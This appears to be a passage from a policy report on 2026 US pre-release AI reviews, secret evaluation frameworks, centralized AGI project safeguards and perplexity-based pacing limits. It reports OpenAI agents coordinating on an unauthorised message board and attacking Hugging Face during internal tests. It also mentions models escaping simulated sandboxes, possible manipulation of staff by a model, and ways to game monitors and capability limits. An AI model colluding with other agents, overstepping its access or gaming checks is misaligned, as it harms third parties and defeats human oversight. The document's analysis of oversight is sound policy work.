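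Trump was due to sign that draft in late May but called off the ceremony. According to Gizmodo, one explanation was that the heads of the leading AI companies could not attend. Another was that David Sacks, then the administration's "AI czar", had told Trump that federal review could slow innovation, help China and eventually become mandatory. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Trump signed the final order less than two weeks after the postponement, O'Brien of the Associated Press reported.

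Officials cut the maximum testing period by two-thirds, to 30 days, after objections about speed, and the order gives no technical reason for that length. A month may be enough to run a fixed set of hacking tests but too short to find abilities that nobody has thought to test. The person who had six months with GPT-4 remembered some dangerous capabilities emerging only after two months.

### The instruction to stop publishing

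On June 9 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Budd (2026) cited that report in a June 26 letter to two White House officials and wrote that CAISI had reportedly been directed to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

In his letter, Budd supported the NSA's involvement and acknowledged the risk that adversaries would steal American technology. But he argued that published findings help outside researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the administration to allow publication "to the extent possible". His office made the letter public a few days later in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

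His objection shows that the demand for openness did not come only from the administration's opponents. The White House could meet much of that demand by publishing evaluations of Chinese models while keeping evaluations of American models secret. Customers would learn about DeepSeek's weaknesses, but outsiders still could not check the government's conclusions about the models most Americans use.

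### Ninety minutes to withdraw two models

On June 12, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a directive that led it to suspend worldwide access to two models it had already released, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, within 90 minutes. Ten days earlier, the administration had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing power. This account comes from Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which a non-profit group filed in a lawsuit against the government. The Congressional Research Service independently mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

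The bureau relied on its power over exports. According to the complaint, no one had used that power before to control access to an AI model. At first, Anthropic could restore access to Mythos 5 only for organisations that government agencies had designated as trusted partners. On June 30 the bureau lifted its restrictions on both models.

The government has something like stop authority, and can use it much faster than the FAA grounded the 737 MAX. That power is separate from the testing process, but it may affect how voluntary the process is. A developer that has seen Commerce shut off a rival's best product in an hour and a half could reasonably hesitate to refuse a request for early access. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

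The chance that someone acts on a finding, *a* in the first section's formula, might therefore be quite high for cyber dangers. The chance that the tests find the danger, *d*, is much harder to estimate because the tests are secret. The complaint is also only one side's account, and the directive may have rested on strong evidence that the government had good reason not to describe.

### The August framework

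On August 3 a White House official said that the voluntary framework had been ready by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. An official reportedly said that some things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

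The next day, officials went through the framework with companies at the White House. Companies without an invitation did not see it. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies present, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement.

Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended or heard about these meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models (those that customers can use only through the developer) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the framework limits which employees can use the model and requires high-security storage and detailed access logs. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.

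The framework excludes open models, whose files anyone can download and run. That may be partly a practical choice, since outsiders can test an open model once it is released. But a developer cannot recall an open model after people have copied it, so a review before release would arguably be more valuable for open models than for closed ones.

### The lawsuit and the 30 withheld records

Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) set out the group's argument that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products, and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts.

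The first response came within two weeks. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes it as 132 pages with nearly everything of substance blacked out. The pages showed little except that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussion. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the identity of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the programme, and the terms of GOLD EAGLE, a related clearinghouse for software flaws.

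On October 30 the government refused to release any of it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. The government did have to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarised the list:

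- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated July 31.
- A draft executive order of May 24, also seven pages long, is the only record that the government identified as covering its legal authority.
- The other 28 records, 46 pages in all, are messages to AI companies that name trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. They date from June 25 to September 17.

The dates of the messages show that officials were approving early access by June 25, more than five weeks before they finished the written framework. The government also said that it drew the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to it, which suggests that at least some of the organisations with early access were already the developers' customers.

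The government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, saying that disclosure could cause "grave damage". That exemption protects only properly classified information, but in August an official had reportedly described the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or classified only some passages. The government also cited exemptions that do not depend on classification, including those for presidential communications and legal advice. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims as of November 6.

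### What is documented and what is secret

The table separates what official documents and news reports have established from what the government has not disclosed.

| Question | Documented or reported | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| What do the tests measure? | Cyber capabilities | The tasks, the scoring and the threshold |
| Which models count? | Closed, state-of-the-art models, according to people briefed on the framework | The models that the NSA has designated |
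| How long does a review take? | Up to 30 days | How long the actual reviews have taken |
| Who gets early access? | Partners named in 28 messages to AI companies | Their names and the criteria for choosing them |
| What follows from a bad result? | The order creates no power to refuse a release | Whether any result has delayed or changed a model |

The last row matters most for judging whether the process makes anyone safer. The public cannot find out whether the reviews have led developers to fix dangerous models or have changed nothing, and the government cannot easily point to any such fixes as a success.

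### Reasons for and against secrecy

Governments have good reasons to keep parts of a cyber test secret. A detailed finding about how a model broke into a system could help someone do the same. Developers could also train a model on published test questions, which would raise its score more than its ability at new tasks. If they knew the threshold, they could try to keep a model's score just below it. Even the list of partners has some value to a spy, because it shows which organisations have access to a powerful model that is not yet on sale.

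But secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Suppose that a benchmark has 100 hacking tasks and a threshold of 50, and that the scoring for eight tasks rejects correct solutions. A model solves 55 tasks, including six of those eight. Its recorded score is 49, so it does not count as a covered model and gets no review. If the benchmark were public, researchers running the same tasks would probably notice that correct solutions were failing. If it is classified, someone with access has to notice, or the government has to show a developer enough of the test to find the error. The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

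Outsiders also cannot judge whether the tests cover the right dangers. The complaint contrasts the framework with what followed the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. The independent groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. They described how some 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Other developers could use that account to check their own systems, but had no way to find out whether the government tests for the same kind of failure.

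The third concern is favouritism. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published and that open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview. Large companies know what the government expects and can prepare for it. Earlier in 2026, the administration had also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". When Commerce then suspended Anthropic's models, outsiders could not tell whether the decision was about security or continued that dispute. The models' cyber capabilities are a plausible security reason for the suspension, and nobody has shown that it was retaliation. But if the government acted properly, secrecy also prevents it from proving that it did.

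Protect Democracy is asking for the procedure, the terms of participation and the criteria for access, not for the classified benchmark or the thresholds. The information it wants would be much less useful to an attacker, so the case for withholding the seven pages of procedure is weaker than the case for withholding test questions. However, outsiders who haven't read those pages cannot be sure that they contain only procedure.

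Governments can also publish test results in a limited form. Britain's AISI, which also tests unreleased models, reported how often one escaped from simulated sandboxes but did not publish instructions for escaping. In another field, American officials have recently preferred to withhold even summaries. The Pentagon's testing office, for example, took down its unclassified annual reports.

### Independent assessors with clearances

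The Federation of American Scientists accepts that the benchmark will stay classified but objects to the NSA both setting the standard and applying it. In the federation's October proposal, Mingyan Liu suggests that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres as outside assessors. These non-profits do long-term technical work for the government. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure facilities and cybersecurity experience. The agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

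The proposal would provide independent evaluation without releasing secrets, as the cleared physicists did for nuclear warheads. The centres do not depend on AI developers for money, so they would have no financial interest in whether a model counted as covered. However, they rely on government funding, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department. A centre whose main customer is the department may find it awkward to report that the NSA has built a bad test. A long-term contract, a duty to report to Congress, and a published, unclassified summary of any disagreement would help.

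Liu concedes that an extra assessor would take time and money but considers both manageable. The added delay could be worthwhile because the extra step has a specific purpose, to catch errors in the benchmark. Within a 30-day limit, though, the assessors would need to check the benchmark in advance, because waiting for each new model would use up time that the evaluators need.

Under the White House accord of September 29, each company is to hire an external auditor, a different kind of outside check. The auditor examines the company's controls and reports to its board, so it would not find a fault in the NSA's benchmark. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned a committee of about ten people to oversee it. The text leaves open the possibility of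 making its steps law. Robles reported a new executive order on the same day, but a month later the government was still withholding the August framework.

### Models that stay inside the company

The 30-day review period is counted back from the day a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners, so it never begins if the developer plans no such release. A company could use its most capable model for months to write code and run experiments, and the government might not know it existed.

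The order does allow developers to ask about models "under development", and CAISI had tested some unreleased ones by May. But at the August meetings, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This is sensible because further training can change a model, so a test of an early version may be a poor guide to what customers eventually get. However, a late review does nothing about risks that arise while the company is still training the model or using it internally.

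The attack on Hugging Face, for example, took place during OpenAI's internal tests, so a review shortly before release would have come too late to prevent it. Anthropic's internal-only model from July might never have had such a review.

Outsiders cannot tell how large the gap is, because companies do not have to announce their internal models and the government does not list the ones it has seen. The Congressional Research Service adds that models could go unexamined if a major developer declined to take part or if officials defined "covered" too narrowly. If the government collected more details about unreleased models, its own systems would become a more attractive target for theft.

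### A government in a hurry

The events of 2026 offer little evidence that state involvement slows AI down. The order describes "overly burdensome regulation" as a threat to innovation and calls for the best and most secure technology to be "deployed rapidly". The agencies finished the framework within 60 days, which is fast for a process involving so many departments.

Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which the Congressional Research Service describes as guidance for accelerating the development and use of AI in national security. The memorandum directs the agencies to work with AI companies to make the strongest models widely available to people working in national security. The agencies must also ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable, and several must help companies protect their data centres and models from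 theft.

The memorandum and the order are compatible, because an agency can test a model's hacking ability and also want to use it. But that interest gives the government a reason to approve models quickly, much as the shuttle programme had a reason to launch. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so it may see a model that is dangerously good at hacking as both a risk and a useful tool. There is no public evidence that this conflict of interest has influenced a designation. It still strengthens the federation's objection, because the official who decides which models need a closer look also runs an agency that stands to benefit from them.

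The process has probably added some friction, since secure storage, access logs and a review spread across several offices all take work. A developer that uses the full 30 days may release its model later than it otherwise would, but the review may cause no delay if the developer runs its own final tests at the same time. The longest interruption on record is the suspension of Anthropic's two models, which lasted up to 18 days and began after their public release.

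## Proposals to tie the pace of AI development to evidence of safety

The federal review gives evaluators up to 30 days with a model, regardless of what they find. In 2025 and 2026, several people proposed rules that would instead let developers proceed only after meeting a safety condition.

### Waiting for a date and waiting for a result

A rule might require a developer to hold a finished model for 30 days before release. The wait would end on schedule even if testers found a serious fault on day 29, and if they ran out of useful tests after a week, the model would sit idle for three more. A conditional rule might instead require the developer to plant 100 attempts at sabotage in a model's ordinary work and show that its monitors catch at least 95 of them, whether that takes four days or two years.

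The conditional rule gives the developer a reason to improve the monitors, because only better monitors will end the wait. Drug companies run long trials for much the same reason. But someone has to decide whether the developer has met the condition, and that person faces the most pressure when the developer has not.

Some companies already have conditional rules, such as the capability levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but they judge for themselves whether they have met the conditions.

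### A government project that its own board could stop

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse imagines that the US government has merged frontier AI development into one project under its direct control, and asks what would make that project less dangerous. The government might not have to buy any companies, because it could use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing hardware that nobody else could train a frontier model, though that reading of the Act is contested. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project is likely or desirable.

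The paper describes only three of the four priorities it announces. It says leaders should keep assessing how hard alignment is, for instance by tracking whether fixes for deception still work as models grow. They should stay willing to give up the goal of building AGI quickly. They should also plan from the start for what happens once AGI exists, including how to use an advantage over rivals without violence or provoking an attack. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that using an advantage this way may be impossible, in which case the project should turn to diplomacy.

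Seven safety features follow from these priorities. The most detailed is a procedure for emergency pauses:

1. A member of the technical staff who suspects an imminent danger asks a designated colleague to halt the training run. While on duty, that colleague has no contact with the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people.
2. Within about an hour, the person who asked for the halt justifies it in writing to the project's auditors and risk monitors.
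3. If the threat looks credible, the board and a senior official in the executive branch hear of it within several more hours.
4. The board decides whether to resume training or extend the pause.

A junior engineer who suspects a problem could therefore stop the work first and argue afterwards, which Thiokol's engineers could not do the night before *Challenger* flew. Toyota gives its assembly workers a similar power through a cable that stops the production line. A saboteur could abuse the proposed power, but Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the risk is tolerable because any long pause would need senior approval.

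The project would also have to stop before and after pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text), before staff start using the model, and before it gets access to new systems or data. At each of these planned checkpoints, the technical team would present a safety case, and work would continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

The table covers all seven features. Hastings-Woodhouse does not rate them. The last two columns are based on what happened at NASA, the FAA and the nuclear weapons laboratories.

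| Feature | Who decides | Evidence required | Under schedule pressure | Under classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and dissent | Technical teams report; a panel settles dissents | Test results each quarter, after set increases in computing power, and when a listed capability appears | Fairly robust, because the triggers are automatic | Works among cleared staff |
| Pauses | Any technical employee at first, then the board; the president can also order one | A suspicion to stop, a safety case to resume | Robust for the first hour, then as strong as the board | Works, but the public may never hear of a pause |
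| Board | Civilian technical experts with powers from Congress | Safety cases | Depends on who appoints the members | Works if members see everything |
| Audit and risk monitoring | A special inspector general; a separate risk team | Project records; estimated odds of catastrophe | Audits hold up better than estimates, which have no settled method | Partly works, through redacted reports to Congress |
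| Geopolitics division | Intelligence analysts separate from the builders | Signs of rivals' progress, such as data centres' power use | Fragile, since an alarming report adds pressure | Outsiders cannot check the analysis |
| Verification project | A national laboratory | Methods that can detect forbidden training | Fairly robust, unless it loses its funding | Robust, because it sits outside the secret project |
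| Automated research plan | Safety teams draft it, the board approves | Limits on AI systems' authority and on how much they speed up research | Fragile, because breaking the limits gains the most time | Depends on the board |

Some of these features would remove friction. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes copying a government system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time for a critical message to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. The dissent process follows the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which three people, ideally from outside the dissenter's chain of command, review a technical objection. A representative can argue the case so that the dissenter stays anonymous, whereas shuttle engineers had to object in front of the managers they were contradicting.

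The design depends mostly on the board. One model for it is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has at most five members, all confirmed by the Senate and no more than three from one party. That board can only make recommendations, so Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the AI board binding power over training and internal use. The AI board would then have explicit authority to order a stop, which the September accord between the White House and AI companies does not provide.

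Hastings-Woodhouse also admits that nobody may be able to write a watertight safety case for a system much more capable than today's. A project that obeyed the rules would then have to pause, perhaps for years. But the president who started the project to beat China would have to let a board delay it indefinitely, and Congress could amend the law that gave the board its power.

### Lighter forms of state control

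Soft nationalisation, the gradual form of government control described in the first section, would leave AI companies privately owned. Analysts of this approach list thirteen groups of policy levers but don't recommend any of them. They expect the US government to choose levers for national security reasons and to avoid slowing American AI unless China and other rivals agree to slow down too. The table shows some of the levers and their probable effects.

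| Lever | Probable effect on speed | Probable effect on outside access |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reports on training runs and incidents | Small | Officials learn more; the public does only if they publish |
| Permanent government staff inside companies | Small | Officials could see internal models that never reach a pre-release review |
| Government seats on company boards | Either way, depending on what the government wants | May bring more secrecy |
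| Defence contracts and joint research | Faster, because of the extra money | Worse if the work becomes classified |
| Approval before large training runs | Slower, by an amount that depends on the test | Better if the agency publishes its reasons |
| Government approval of customers | Little effect on training, slower sales | Independent researchers may lose access |
| Ban on training above a threshold | Stops the largest runs | Little direct effect |

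Of these levers, approval before training is the closest to a conditional rule, and it resembles the central approval that Forethought's researchers wanted people to explore. But it could become a formality if the agency asked for documents but had no staff able to judge them, as happened with parts of the MAX.

Placing government staff inside a company would be a cheaper first step. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps resident inspectors at power plants. An inspector who spent months at an AI company might notice things a visiting team would miss, but might also come to share the employees' view of which anomalies are normal.

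### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a conditional rule for the whole industry. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI capabilities come mostly from one process, training a model to predict a very large body of text, and that developers should measure progress by how well their models do it. The measure is called perplexity. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If *p* is the probability it gave to a token that actually came next, and the text has *N* tokens, then

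log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (the sum of ln *p* over all *N* tokens)

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, where a lower figure means better prediction. With natural logarithms, 0.69 means that the model's average uncertainty is about that of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki also published OpenAI's scores for 13 models, which gave competitors a clearer idea of the company's progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity (also called pretraining loss) had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. The test used only a small amount of text from OpenAI's own code, so the size of the acceleration is uncertain.

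Under the proposal, developers would agree on a first limit and not train past it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. One possible milestone is developing a successor to monitoring models by reading their chain of thought, a method the UK's AISI has found increasingly unreliable.

On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve. Developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and that every leading developer should promise the same.

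The statement leaves out most of what would turn that promise into a rule. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the statement does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. Downes (2026), commenting on the statement, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI gave up something of commercial value by publishing its scores. But the proposal does not yet include independent evaluation or give anyone the authority to order a stop.

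### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores, offered to work on shared measures, and called perplexity an excellent research tool. But he thought a limit based on perplexity would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push developers toward more reinforcement learning.

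OpenAI's models support the first criticism. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same perplexity but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and does not affect the perplexity score. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop at GPT-4's perplexity, OpenAI could probably still have made most of its progress up to late 2025.

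In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure how much a cap would slow progress. Ivanov estimated that models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open models did overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent, so a cap might halve the speed of progress at most. The estimate comes from open models, and Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to closed ones. The estimate could be too low if companies that could no longer improve pretraining put all their effort into other methods.

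That shift is Kaplan's third worry. Reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own, so a limit meant to make AI safer could lead companies to rely more on a riskier kind of training. Boeing did something similar when it gave MCAS more power to meet a safety requirement. Companies could also use the wait to invent better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit loosened.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) illustrates gaming the limit with the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it is.

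Even honest companies would have trouble comparing their scores. The forum user Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose that two models predict a sentence equally well, and that −ln *p* adds up to 7 for each. If one model divides the sentence into 10 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.70. If the other divides it into 14, its log-perplexity is 0.50, so it seems much closer to the limit.

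OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this was not hard and that nobody had made a specific proposal yet. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove most of the problem in the example. Pachocki had already acknowledged that the measure is hard to compare across companies and does not capture advances outside pretraining. He wanted limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be good but weaker than other ways to slow development. They also think it would be harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because it at least involves a number.

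Other measures could cover part of what perplexity misses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much AI research the company's models do, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman preferred caps on computing power or mandatory delays before deployment. Those would be easier to check, but they would again impose a fixed wait, which ends whether or not anyone has learned anything.

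Perplexity measures capability, not safety. It would determine when developers should stop, and the monitoring milestone would determine when they could continue. Most of the argument has been about when to stop, but the milestone for continuing is probably harder to define.

### Overseers, and conditions that start to bind

A project might also gain control over the people who oversee it, as the shuttle programme gradually did with NASA's safety panel. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes separating roles to prevent this. The people who estimate risk would not decide how much of it to accept, and the analysts who track China would not work for the teams building AGI, because those teams could use an exaggerated threat to justify going faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their work less cautious.

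A 1983 National Research Council report on federal risk assessment stopped short of recommending fully separate staffs because they might communicate less with each other. Hastings-Woodhouse would accept that risk and hold weekly joint meetings. A separate staff may also be harder to recruit, since a merged project would already employ many of the people who understand frontier models. The paper suggests recruiting from independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research.

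Anthropic plans something similar without a law requiring it. It intends to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Several organisations would be harder to influence than one, but the company would have invited all of them.

Conditions can also weaken even if the overseers are honest. By late 2024, Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was pulling ahead, and OpenAI later reserved a similar right. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a single national project could keep one set of thresholds because it would have no domestic competitors. But China would still be a competitor, and an official who wanted to relax a threshold could cite that competition.

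A developer may not even need to change the threshold. Take the sabotage test from the start of this section, and suppose that the monitors really catch only 90 percent of attempts. They have about a 5.8 percent chance of catching 95 or more out of 100 by luck. If the developer can repeat the test ten times with new attempts and count the best result, the chance of passing at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.058)^10 ≈ 0.45

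The written condition is the same, and the monitors are no better. An independent evaluator could prevent this by limiting the number of attempts in advance or by counting all attempts together.

### If rivals do not wait

Many people inside the companies say they want to slow down but cannot do it alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Altman said the industry might have to pace development so that society could prepare. That July, according to Fortune (2026), researchers at the leading companies asked for government support of an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI development deliberately. By September, executives were urging governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Jacob Coxon,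 a researcher who was leaving Anthropic, was less sympathetic, writing that neither company was "acting responsibly". A company can sincerely want a common rule and still use the lack of one as a reason to continue.

Altman and Brockman respond to the worry about rivals by arguing that limits should be shared, so that cautious developers do not fall behind. Chinese developers would then have to accept the limits too, and someone would have to check compliance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the computation used in a training run. Inspectors would track AI chips and verify what people used them for, so neither country would have to trust the other.

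Hastings-Woodhouse's verification project is meant to have such methods ready before anyone needs them. If the board halted American training for a long period, the government would tell China, ideally show it evidence of the danger, and try to negotiate a treaty. The technical part has a precedent from 1988, when the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways to measure each other's underground nuclear explosions while still competing in weapons.

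AI is harder to inspect, because a data centre leaves no physical trace that distinguishes a permitted computation from a forbidden one. One solution is to build the controls into the chips. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an estimate that engineers could develop convincing prototypes in about 18 months of concerted work, but manufacturing the chips and installing them in the world's data centres would take longer. According to the 2025 proposal for an agreement, new ways of developing AI could also undermine such an agreement. If a better algorithm lets someone train a dangerous system with a tenth of the computation, a cap that was low enough when the countries signed would no longer prevent it.
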